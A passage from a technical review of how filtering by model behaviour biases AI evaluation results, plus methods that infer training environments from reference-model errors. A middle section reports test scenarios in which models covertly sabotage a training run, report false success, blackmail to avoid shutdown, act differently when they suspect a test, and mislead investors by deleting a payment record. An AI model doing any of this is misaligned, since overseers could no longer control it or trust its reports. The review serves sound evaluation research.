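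The gap also equals the share of transcripts dropped, multiplied by the difference between the harmful rates among kept and dropped transcripts. In the first case, 2.5% of the dropped transcripts are harmful, and 0.40 × (15% − 2.5%) is again 5 points. A filter that drops very few transcripts therefore can't change the rate much. But readers who learn only that 600 of 1,000 transcripts were kept, and that 15% of those were harmful, can't calculate the overall rate. It could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, depending on how many of the 400 dropped transcripts were harmful.

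### Reasoning tests that keep only correct answers

Pan and Pan apply the formula to tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Some researchers run such tests only on questions the model answered correctly.

The test problems were short whole-number calculations, each with 1 to 11 operations that a program could edit. The model solved the original problem, and C was 1 if its answer was right. In a separate request, the model received the same problem with one intermediate value overwritten. The program calculated the new answer, and A was 1 if the model gave that answer, which Pan and Pan call compliance. Because the program can calculate the new answer for every problem, they could measure compliance whether or not the model's original answer was right.

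They tested four models whose accuracy was below 100%, two from ZhipuAI and two from DeepSeek.

| Model | Problems | Original answers correct | Compliance, all problems | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 (−3.4 to +6.6) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 (−2.6 to +7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 (+4.3 to +10.4) |
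| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 (+0.2 to +11.8) |

All four gaps are positive, although two of the intervals include zero. In the pooled data, the odds of compliance were 1.70 times as high when the original answer was correct, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The filter also changes the order of the models. v4-pro has the highest compliance on all problems, ahead of v4-flash and GLM-5.3, but falls below both on correctly answered problems. A leaderboard would show this new order even though the three filtered rates are within a point of each other, which is too small a difference to rank the models reliably.

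Compliance is only a rough stand-in for faithfulness in this experiment. The model receives the edited problem as a new task, so complying means solving it, and unsurprisingly, a model that solves one version tends to solve the other. The selection effect is real, but its size could be quite different in a test that edits the model's own reasoning or uses ordinary language. Pan and Pan measured the gap at accuracies well below 100% only on arithmetic problems.

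Part of the gap arises because the correct answers come disproportionately from easier problems. GLM-5.3 got 75% of the one-operation problems right and complied on 92% of them. With seven operations, the figures were 42% and 32%. Writing D for the number of operations, Pan and Pan divide the covariance into two parts:

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A|D], E[C|D]) + E[Cov(A, C|D)]

The first part comes from differences between problems with different numbers of operations, and the second from the association that remains among problems with the same number of operations. For GLM-5.3, the first part accounts for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8%, with an interval of 27% to 69%. For v4-flash, it accounts for 21.9%, but the interval is too wide to be informative.

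Most of the gap remains unexplained, and the results don't show that difficulty causes 42.8% of it. When Pan and Pan grouped the same GLM-5.3 results by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share fell to 26.6%. The number of operations is also an unreliable measure of difficulty, since compliance rose back to 55% on problems with 11 operations.

An evaluator who has only the correctly answered problems can try to correct for that selection by giving more weight to the long ones. Pan and Pan tested two versions of this correction on GLM-5.3. These lowered the compliance rate from 58.1% to 56.4% and 55.5%, still well above the true 50.7%.

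In a small follow-up, Pan and Pan planted a wrong value in each problem and instructed the models to rely on it. DeepSeek-v4-pro followed the wrong value in all 12 cases they could score. In a representative case, the model derived the correct result but gave the planted value as its final answer, a clear mismatch between reasoning and answer. Because all 12 answers were wrong, an evaluation restricted to correct answers would have discarded these cases, the most telling in the follow-up.

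Pan and Pan also examined 18 papers and found that filtering varies even within a paper. Arcuschin and colleagues kept only correct responses when looking for shortcuts in answers to Putnam mathematics competition problems, but not in another analysis. Bogdan and colleagues kept only correct reasoning on one benchmark and balanced right and wrong answers on another. Some filters depend on the model's behaviour but not on correctness. For example, Tutek and colleagues kept questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Pan and Pan chose the papers for comparison and did not sample them, so their review can't be used to estimate how common these filters are.

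### Refusals and unreadable answers

Evaluators often filter by behaviour unintentionally, when they drop responses that are hard to score. Dropping refusals matters most. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 700, and gives 60 unsafe answers to the other 300. It fails on 6% of all requests and 20% of those it answers. Its successor refuses 900 and gives 40 unsafe answers to the other 100, so it fails on 4% of all requests and 40% of those it answers. The successor gives fewer unsafe answers, but an evaluator who leaves out refusals would report that the failure rate had doubled.

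On harmless requests, the refusals may be the very failures the test is meant to count, and leaving them out would hide them completely.

Answers that a scoring program can't read cause a similar problem. In their GLM-5.3 run, Pan and Pan counted 72 missing or unreadable responses out of 1,000 as non-compliant. Leaving these out raises the compliance rate from 50.7% to 54.6% but barely changes the selection gap, which falls from 7.36 to 7.14 points. For GLM-5.2, the gap falls from 1.57 to 0.92 points. In a trial with a different kind of problem, the program could read only 3 of 20 answers to the edited versions, so Pan and Pan sensibly excluded that run from their evidence.

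If there is no obvious way to score the unreadable answers, an evaluator can calculate the failure rate twice, first treating them all as safe and then treating them all as unsafe. With 50 unsafe and 40 unreadable answers out of 1,000, the rate lies between 5% and 9%. Dropping the unreadable ones gives 5.2%, which is near the bottom of that range. The true rate may be much higher if, for instance, the unreadable answers are mostly long harmful ones that the system cut off.

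### Results split by stated test awareness

Safety evaluators have reason to check whether a model writes that it may be in a test, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with real users. Transcripts in which the model states no such suspicion therefore seem more trustworthy.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for such a split. It follows 2025 experiments in which models blackmailed a simulated user to avoid a shutdown. In one of the new scenarios, the tested model acts as a research agent at an AI company. The team is about to start a training run that removes a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it.

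Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it replaced the procedure's data with zeros, so the training changed nothing, and then reported success.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). Keeping only the runs without stated suspicion would lower the reported rate from 55% to 50%. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 32% to 81% and 22% to 78%, so Lynch and colleagues rightly call the split weak evidence either way.

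The comparison between models looks more suggestive, but it rests on essentially one data point, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model stated a suspicion more often than any other and accounts for 11 of the 12 covert sabotages in the experiment. Lynch and colleagues find this striking and cannot rule out that both tendencies come from the same recognition of the scenario as a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a suspicion second most often, in 5 of 20 runs, but never sabotaged the work covertly. The researchers had also developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its content already depended on how those models behaved. They warn against using the results to rank models.

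Even a large difference between the two slices would not be enough to identify its cause. Suppose the model had sabotaged the work in all 12 runs where it stated suspicion and in none of the others. Suspicion might have led to sabotage because the model concluded that nobody would be harmed. Or planning the sabotage might have led the model to examine its surroundings and notice that they were artificial. An implausible detail that appeared in only some of the simulations could also have caused both. Counting the transcripts in each slice cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for real deployments.

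Labelling runs by stated suspicion also misses some in which the model suspects a test. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always put into words. Some of the runs labelled unsuspecting are therefore mislabelled, which would usually make the difference between suspecting and unsuspecting runs look smaller than it is.

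The size of the slice also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic found that statements of test awareness were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. If such statements appear in 10% of an older model's runs and 50% of a newer model's, comparing the models on their remaining runs means comparing them on different sets of scenarios. The newer model's set probably contains the more convincing scenarios.

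Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were many variants of three scenarios, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic expected it to be aware of this in every variant, even when it didn't say so. On that reasoning, publishing only the runs without stated suspicion would have been misleading. But withholding the results is also a selection based on the model's behaviour, and it leaves readers with no rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic could have published all the results with a warning that the model was probably aware of being tested.

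### From a slice to an experiment

Endogenous slices are useful when the question is about the slice itself. Chen and colleagues, whose work is among the 18 papers in Pan and Pan's review, kept cases in which adding a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Exactly those cases are needed to check whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that swayed it. Lynch and colleagues separate secret sabotage from interventions that the model disclosed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also interfered with the training run without permission in 11 of its 20 runs, but it told the team each time. Whether the model disclosed its interference matters for oversight, even though the grouping depends entirely on what the model did.

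A single transcript can also show that a behaviour is possible. For their main example of sabotage, Lynch and colleagues chose a run in which Gemini stated no suspicion that it was being tested. That run shows that covert sabotage can occur without such a statement, but not how often it does.

Such slices can also suggest what to test next. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helps a founder close a failed startup, and the files show a payment of $35,000 to the founder's personal account. In one run, the model sent investors a misleading notice and later deleted the line recording the payment. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found a draft with an instruction to keep the higher figure from investors, and warned them not to rely on the notice.

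Grouping the runs by whether the model opened that draft may not isolate the draft's effect, because the model chooses which files to open, and one that was suspicious from the start would probably open more of them. A better test would put the text of the draft into the first message for a random half of the runs. Because the evaluator would then control which runs contained the text, any difference beyond chance would be an effect of the text.

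When an experiment is impossible, the evaluator should report results for all the examples alongside those for the selected ones. Four counts are enough for readers to compute both compliance rates and the gap between them. For GLM-5.3, there were 299 compliant and 216 non-compliant results among the problems it had answered correctly, and 208 compliant and 277 non-compliant results among the rest. Pan and Pan recommend using every example whenever the behaviour can be measured on all of them.

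However, the extra examples can be ambiguous. The four models complied on 38% to 51% of the problems they had first got wrong, but Pan and Pan cannot tell how much of this came from using the edited value and how much was coincidence. The filtered rate may therefore be a cleaner measurement, even though it covers fewer cases.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model as well aligned, with a rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's. The card also reports an experiment, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, in which researchers tried to vary test awareness directly by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful operator instructions and with misuse by users, while other evaluations changed little. Because the researchers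 imposed the change, the experiment is better evidence of whether test awareness affects behaviour than sorting transcripts by what the model wrote.

There are still two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which would make the ordinary results too favourable. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users and the ordinary results would be about right. According to thezvi, the intervention also reduced stated awareness without much effect on unstated awareness, so the model may often have still suspected a test without saying so.

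## Inferring environments from a reference model's errors

A model's errors can indicate what it relied on. A classifier that recognises cows by the pasture behind them will misclassify cows on beaches, so its errors are roughly a list of the photographs in which the background doesn't match the animal. Several training methods use such a list in place of group labels. They train a reference model, divide the training data according to its errors or representations, and then train another model to do well on every part. Dividing a test set by the tested model's own errors, however, gives one slice with a failure rate of 100% and one with 0%, which doesn't explain the failures.

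### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs environments as input. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, obtain them by using the IRM penalty in reverse. Their method, EIIL, has four steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a soft assignment, which is a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2. The starting values are random.
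3. Adjust these probabilities to make the invariance penalty as large as possible.
4. Draw each example's environment from its final probability, and train a new model from scratch on the two environments with an invariance-based method.

The objective in step 3 is

maximise over q:  Σₑ | the derivative of R̃ᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1 |

where  R̃ᵉ(Φ) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Φ is the frozen reference model, N is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss on one example, qᵢ(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e, and w is the dummy multiplier from IRM. IRM keeps the environments fixed and looks for a model with a small penalty, whereas this step keeps the model fixed and looks for environments with a large one. The assignments are probabilities rather than yes-or-no choices so that a computer can adjust them gradually.

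The coloured digits show what the search finds. Take 1,000 training images in which colour matches the label 85% of the time, and a reference model that has learned to use only colour. Its score is +1.73 for green images and −1.73 for red ones. There are four kinds of example:

| Label | Colour | Images | Reference model | Derivative of the loss, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | 425 | Right | −0.26 |
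| 0 | Red | 425 | Right | −0.26 |
| 1 | Red | 75 | Wrong | +1.47 |
| 0 | Green | 75 | Wrong | +1.47 |

Over the whole dataset the derivatives cancel, because 850 × 0.26 and 150 × 1.47 are both about 221. They also nearly cancel within each half of a random split. The objective is largest when one environment contains all the negative derivatives and the other all the positive ones, which gives 0.221 + 0.221, or about 0.44. The hand-made environments from the IRM paper, where colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of the images, give only about 0.09.

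EIIL therefore separates the images where colour and label agree from those where they disagree, without any record of colour. Green always means 1 in one environment and always means 0 in the other, so no single rule based on colour predicts the label in both. Shape matches the label in 75% of the images in each environment. A model trained on the inferred environments reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the hand-made environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance, but EIIL had no environment labels.

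A search for the largest violation can also produce a trivial split. The penalty is based on the condition that examples with the same representation should have the same average label in every environment. Putting every example labelled 1 in one environment and every example labelled 0 in the other violates this condition as badly as possible, but we learn nothing about colour from it. In the toy case, the derivatives cancel under such a split, so the objective above avoids it. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) adds an explicit term to a similar method to discourage such splits. Without the term, worst-case accuracy on an income-prediction task fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as with ordinary training.

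### Results on photographs and comments

Creager and colleagues also tested EIIL on the Waterbirds photographs and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Ordinary classifiers tend to treat mentions of certain identities, such as a religion, as a sign of toxicity. For both datasets, the final step used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest.

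| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.3% |
| Waterbirds | EIIL | 96.9% | 78.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO with true group labels | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| CivilComments | EIIL | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO with true group labels | 89.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL achieved about three-quarters of the gain that true group labels would have given on Waterbirds, and about two-thirds on CivilComments. The worst group in Waterbirds, water birds against land backgrounds, has only 56 training photographs. EIIL placed most of the photographs in which bird and background conflict in the same inferred environment.

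CivilComments has 269,038 training comments, so adjusting a probability for each one was slow. Creager and colleagues instead sorted the comments by the reference model's confidence and separated them by label within each confidence level. On this dataset, that split the comments into those the reference model got wrong and those it got right. They also tuned all the methods on validation data with group labels, so their method still needed some group labels.

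### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, start from the same split and skip the search for environments. They train a model for a limited time, collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E, and train a second model that gives those examples more weight:

minimise over θ:  λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ(θ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss of a model with weights θ on example i, and λ is how many times each error counts. The idea is that the errors come mostly from the group that ordinary training neglects.

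In the toy case, the error set contains the 150 images where colour and label disagree. Weighting these images by λ = 5.67 makes them count as much as the other 850, so colour matches the label half the time and is useless for prediction, while shape still matches 75% of the time. The choice of λ matters a great deal, because with λ = 20 colour is wrong in 78% of the weighted data, and the second model could do better by reversing the colour rule than by using shape.

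The next table gives the worst-group accuracies, followed by two checks that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues made with the true group labels. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Group DRO with true labels | Share of the worst group that is in the error set | Share of the error set that is from the worst group |
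|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| Blond hair | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

The method closes 75% of the gap to group DRO on average. Part of this improvement may come from balancing the labels. Many of the errors were water birds over water, which have a helpful background but a rare label. Removing these from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 80.7%.

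The last two columns show that the error set catches most of the neglected group but consists mainly of other examples. On Waterbirds, the error set had roughly 257 photographs, including 49 of the 56 that showed water birds against land backgrounds. The other examples do little harm in training. Replacing every photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular errors.

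### Heterogeneous Risk Minimization

Even hand-labelled environments can be too coarse to reveal a spurious feature. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs, each signed by its photographer. A dataset has two labelled environments, which are themselves mixtures:

| Labelled environment | Share of photographs | Cats | Dogs |
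|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | In water, signed Irma | On grass, signed Eric |
| A | 10% | On grass, signed Eric | In water, signed Irma |
| B | 90% | In water, signed Eric | On grass, signed Irma |
| B | 10% | On grass, signed Irma | In water, signed Eric |

Irma's photographs are mostly of cats in environment A and mostly of dogs in environment B, so an invariance-based method will discard the signature. But 90% of the cats are in water in both environments, so the background looks as reliable as the animal and the method keeps it. Separating the four rows would solve the problem, because the link between background and animal is reversed within each labelled environment.

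Heterogeneous Risk Minimization looks for such finer divisions by alternating between clustering and invariant learning. It first fits several prediction rules to the pooled data and assigns each example to a cluster, with a higher probability for clusters whose rule predicts its label well. It then treats the clusters as environments and trains a model that can drop any feature whose relation to the label varies between them. The dropped features become the input for the next round of clustering.

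Repeating the cycle helps because the clusters are easier to tell apart without the invariant features, and better clusters then reveal more of the spurious features. Liu, Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each half of the cycle can reach the right answer if the other half already has. This doesn't guarantee that the cycle will reach the right answer from a poor start.

In one simulation, 95% of the training data came from an environment where a spurious variable tracked the outcome, and 5% came from one where the relation was reversed. Across ten test environments, the largest prediction error was 0.608 with ordinary training, 0.613 with EIIL, 0.577 after one round of the proposed method and 0.465 after its full cycle. With the true environment labels, IRM's largest error was 0.472. On real data about insurance, income and house prices, the full cycle was best in 16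 of 18 test environments.

The method selects columns from tables of named variables. Huang and colleagues point out that it can't handle images or text, which need a neural network to extract features, and that a later extension takes a lot of computation for large models. An evaluator could still apply the original method to a table of prompt attributes such as language, length and number of turns.

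### ProME

A frozen reference model may represent the data quite differently from the model that is later trained on its environments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, a paper from August, avoid this mismatch by taking the environments from the model during its own training. After a short period of ordinary training, they compute a prototype for each class, which is the average representation of its training examples, scaled to length one. Each example then gets a prototype margin:

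s(x, y) = cos(φ(x), μ_own) − cos(φ(x), μ_other)

where φ(x) is the example's representation, μ_own is the prototype of its correct class, μ_other is that of the other class, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. A water bird over water might have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, giving a margin of 0.5. A water bird over land might have 0.55 and 0.60, giving −0.05.

ProME splits the training examples at the median margin, then continues training with penalties for differences between the two halves. In the standard version, the split stays fixed. A median split works even if the model makes no errors on its training data, in which case Just Train Twice would have an empty error set. However, the low-margin half must contain many ordinary examples. If 5% of all training examples conflict with the spurious feature, they can make up at most 10% of that half.

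In a second stage, Wang and colleagues take several saved versions of the model and fit a new final layer to each, keeping the other layers frozen. They fit these layers on validation data with group labels, giving every group equal weight. They then keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the same data.

Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, the blond-hair task and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The gain was 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.3 on the blond-hair task and 7.0 on CivilComments. Wang and colleagues took the earlier figures from published papers, so other differences in training may explain some of the gain.

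Their controlled comparison on Waterbirds gives little reason to credit the environments:

| Training before the final layer is refitted | Worst-group accuracy before refitting | Worst-group accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margins of the model in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by margins of a frozen reference model | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| Split by losses of the model in training | 81.2% | 91.6% |
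| Split by margins, but no invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Taking the margins from the model in training gave a ten-point advantage over taking them from a frozen reference model, but refitting the final layer with group labels removed that advantage. In shorter runs on CivilComments, refitting also shrank the gap between the best and worst variants from 9.98 points to 0.34. The headline result is therefore good evidence that refitting with group-labelled data helps, but weak evidence that inferring environments does.

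Wang and colleagues call their partition "endogenous" because it comes from an earlier stage of the model they then train with it, and they call a partition from a separate frozen model "exogenous". Their terms describe which model made the partition, but for test slices the same terms describe what membership depends on. Both of their partitions are endogenous in this second sense, because computing a margin requires the correct label, which is the outcome an invariant learner predicts.

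### The reference model must have relied on the spurious feature

Suppose the reference model in the toy case had learned shape instead of colour. Its errors would be the images with flipped labels, and EIIL would put these in one environment and all the others in a second. Shape would never match the label in the first environment and always match it in the second, while colour would match it 85% of the time in both. An invariance-based method would therefore discard shape and keep colour, when it should do the opposite.

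Creager and colleagues tested this by changing how many labels they flipped. With more than 20% flipped, shape predicted the labels poorly, ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with hand-made environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, ordinary training produced a model that relied on shape and did well, and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every level when they supplied a reference model programmed to use colour, but writing such a model requires already knowing the spurious feature.

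The other methods have similar weaknesses. Just Train Twice assumes that the first model's errors come from the neglected group, and ProME assumes that ordinary training learns the spurious feature first. Heterogeneous Risk Minimization doesn't need a biased reference model, but its first clusters must reflect some of the variation in the spurious relation.

A reference model's errors can be informative even if it doesn't rely completely on the spurious feature. An ordinarily trained model classifies most Waterbirds photographs correctly, but its errors were still useful, especially when Creager and colleagues stopped training early. They suspect that the model learns easy features, such as background, first. Just Train Twice also worked best when the first model had trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data. A model that trains too long can memorise the exceptions, leaving few errors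 to use. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns of this and notes that wrongly inferred groups can block EIIL's second stage.

Choosing when to stop is difficult without group labels. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on blond hair. Both lower figures are below those for ordinary training in the table above, although the ordinarily trained model was tuned with group labels. A few labels can be enough if someone knows which groups to label. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation photographs gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, while half as many gave 76.0%.

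When Huang and colleagues tested EIIL without group-labelled tuning, its worst-case accuracy was far above that of ordinary training on the income task (70.2% against 40.7%) and on coloured digits (63.1% against 21.7%). It did no better than ordinary training on photographs and text. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.6% against 72.8%, and accuracy on the hardest subset of SNLI, another task about pairs of sentences, was 51.7% against 52.6%. Huang and colleagues were presenting a competing method, but their explanation fits the other evidence. A reference model trained for 500 steps led to slightly better validation accuracy than one trained for 100 (95.8% against 94.7%), even though the resulting models behaved very differently on the test groups. Tuning on validation data that resemble the training data can therefore select a reference model that is worse for finding environments.

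### Using the idea with language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, but language models also learn spurious features. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learn to associate superficial cues with particular tools. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses reward models, which score responses during training and can rely on length or style instead of quality.

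Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, used environment inference to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. A classifier divides the training conversations into two groups to maximize the difference in their average reward, while the language model is trained to earn high reward and reduce that difference. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's response in 40.4% of comparisons and a standard method's response in 25.9%, with ties in the rest. Without the grouping, the figures were 31.1% and 30.1%.

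This is a training result and doesn't give an evaluator a slice to report. Zheng and colleagues describe the groups by how quickly the reward improves, not by what the prompts have in common. The classifier also takes the model's responses as input, so the groups depend partly on the model's own behaviour.

The test subsets that Huang and colleagues built for SNLI are closer to an audit. The task is to judge how a second sentence relates to a first, but they trained a reference model on only the second, so any skill it had must have come from regularities in that sentence's wording. It was confidently right on 67% of the examples and confidently wrong on 16%. A separate model given both sentences was 94.7% accurate on the examples the reference model got confidently right, but only 52.6% accurate on those it got confidently wrong. The reference model's errors had therefore identified a slice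 with a very high error rate in text that nobody had labelled by group. This worked because Huang and colleagues restricted the reference model's input, so they did not have to rely on ordinary training to pick up the spurious feature.

An evaluator could build a slice of a safety test from the errors of a small classifier trained to predict from keywords alone whether a request is harmful. These errors would include harmful requests in innocent words and harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about killing a frozen computer process. If the tested model fails on 12% of these prompts and 1% of the others, it may be relying on vocabulary too. The slice is exogenous for this evaluation if the evaluator fixes it before the tested model responds. However, the errors would also include ambiguous and mislabelled prompts, which could raise the failure rate even if the tested model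 doesn't rely on vocabulary.

High worst-group accuracy after retraining is not evidence that a method would find slices an evaluator can use. On MultiNLI, Just Train Twice raised accuracy on the worst group by 4.7 points, although only 2.2% of the examples in its error set came from that group. An evaluator who read 100 examples from that set would find about two from the group, and would probably not notice what they had in common. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to the model also cannot retrain it.

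Open-ended responses have no single correct label from which to compute an error or a margin, but they can contain more information than a label. Lopez-Paz proposes treating the context of a question, such as a persona, a framing or a language, as its environment. The model would list contexts that might change its answer, respond in each, and extract what the responses share. An evaluator could use this list to look for contexts in which a safe response becomes unsafe. This method needs no biased reference model, but it would miss any context the model doesn't list.

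Just Train Twice, ProME and EIIL (as tested) also divide the data into only two parts. If a language model fails on Thai prompts, on long documents and on requests framed as fiction, all these failures could end up in the same part, and the evaluator would still have to separate them.

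## Why unlabelled data alone cannot identify the right environments

EIIL, which infers environments from a reference model's errors, works on the coloured digits because ordinary training learns colour, and colour happens to be the spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions or information, no method can work out from the data which feature is spurious. When examples from different environments are pooled with no record of which came from which, their inputs and labels do not determine which features are invariant, however many examples there are.

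Like Peters and colleagues, Lin and colleagues count the direct causes of the label as its invariant features.

### One dataset from two processes

The proof starts from an example with two features and a label, each 0 or 1. In the coloured digits, the first feature is shape and the second is colour. The label is 1 half the time, and the other probabilities depend only on which features match the label.

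One process is that of the original coloured digits, where shape is the cause. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, while colour matches 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment, or 85% in an equal mixture. In the other process, colour is the cause and matches 85% of the time in both environments. Shape matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, which averages 75%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same mixture for both:

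| | Shape is the cause | Colour is the cause | Share of the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape matches | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Only colour matches | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

With 10,000 images, half from each environment, the expected counts are:

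| | Shape is the cause: first environment | Shape is the cause: second | Colour is the cause: first environment | Colour is the cause: second | Either pair, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Only shape matches | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 |
| Only colour matches | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither matches | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 | 375 |

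The two pairs differ when the environments are kept apart. In the first pair, shape matches the label in 3,750 images in each environment, while colour matches it in 4,000 in one and 4,500 in the other. In the second pair, colour matches the label in 4,250 images in each environment, while shape matches it in 4,000 in one and 3,500 in the other. After shuffling, the two datasets are the same, and another million images would only make the estimates of the same four shares more precise. A person would say that shape must be the cause because they already know, from outside the data, that colour doesn't make a digit a 7.

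Theorem 1 in the paper generalises the example. For any dataset pooled from several environments, as long as its spurious features are related to the label, a different process could have produced exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. In that process, the invariant features are a different set, which includes at least one feature that was spurious in the original. For one invariant feature v, spurious features s and a label y, the proof rests on an identity that holds for any distribution:

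P(v, s, y) = P(s) · P(y | s) · P(v | y, s)

Read from left to right, this describes a process that generates the same data. It draws the spurious features first, then the label given those features, and then the old invariant feature given both, so the spurious features now cause the label.

### Two experiments with coloured digits

Lin and colleagues built both versions of the digits and trained several methods on each. The spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of the test images.

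| Training | Given environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary, on the true cause alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Every method without environment labels did badly on at least one version, including Learning from Failure, which trains a second model to concentrate on examples that a deliberately biased first model gets wrong. EIIL reached 74.0% training accuracy on the version where colour was the cause. This is close to the 75% available from shape alone, so EIIL apparently ignored colour there too. IRM did well on both versions because it also had the environment labels, which differed between the two versions.

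In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) accept the impossibility result and test what it means for their own method. XRM trains two classifiers, each on a random half of the data. When one confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM often replaces that example's label with the wrong prediction. This pushes both classifiers towards whatever is easiest to learn. The examples that either classifier gets wrong after training form one environment, and the rest form the other.

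XRM needs no group labels, even for tuning, which removes a weakness of EIIL and Just Train Twice. Combined with group DRO, it averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, the blond-hair task, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Group DRO with human group labels averaged 80.5%, and Just Train Twice without group-labelled tuning averaged 58.9%.

On four versions of the coloured digits, the results depended on which feature was the cause:

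| Cause of the label | Feature with the stronger pooled link to the label | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 40% |

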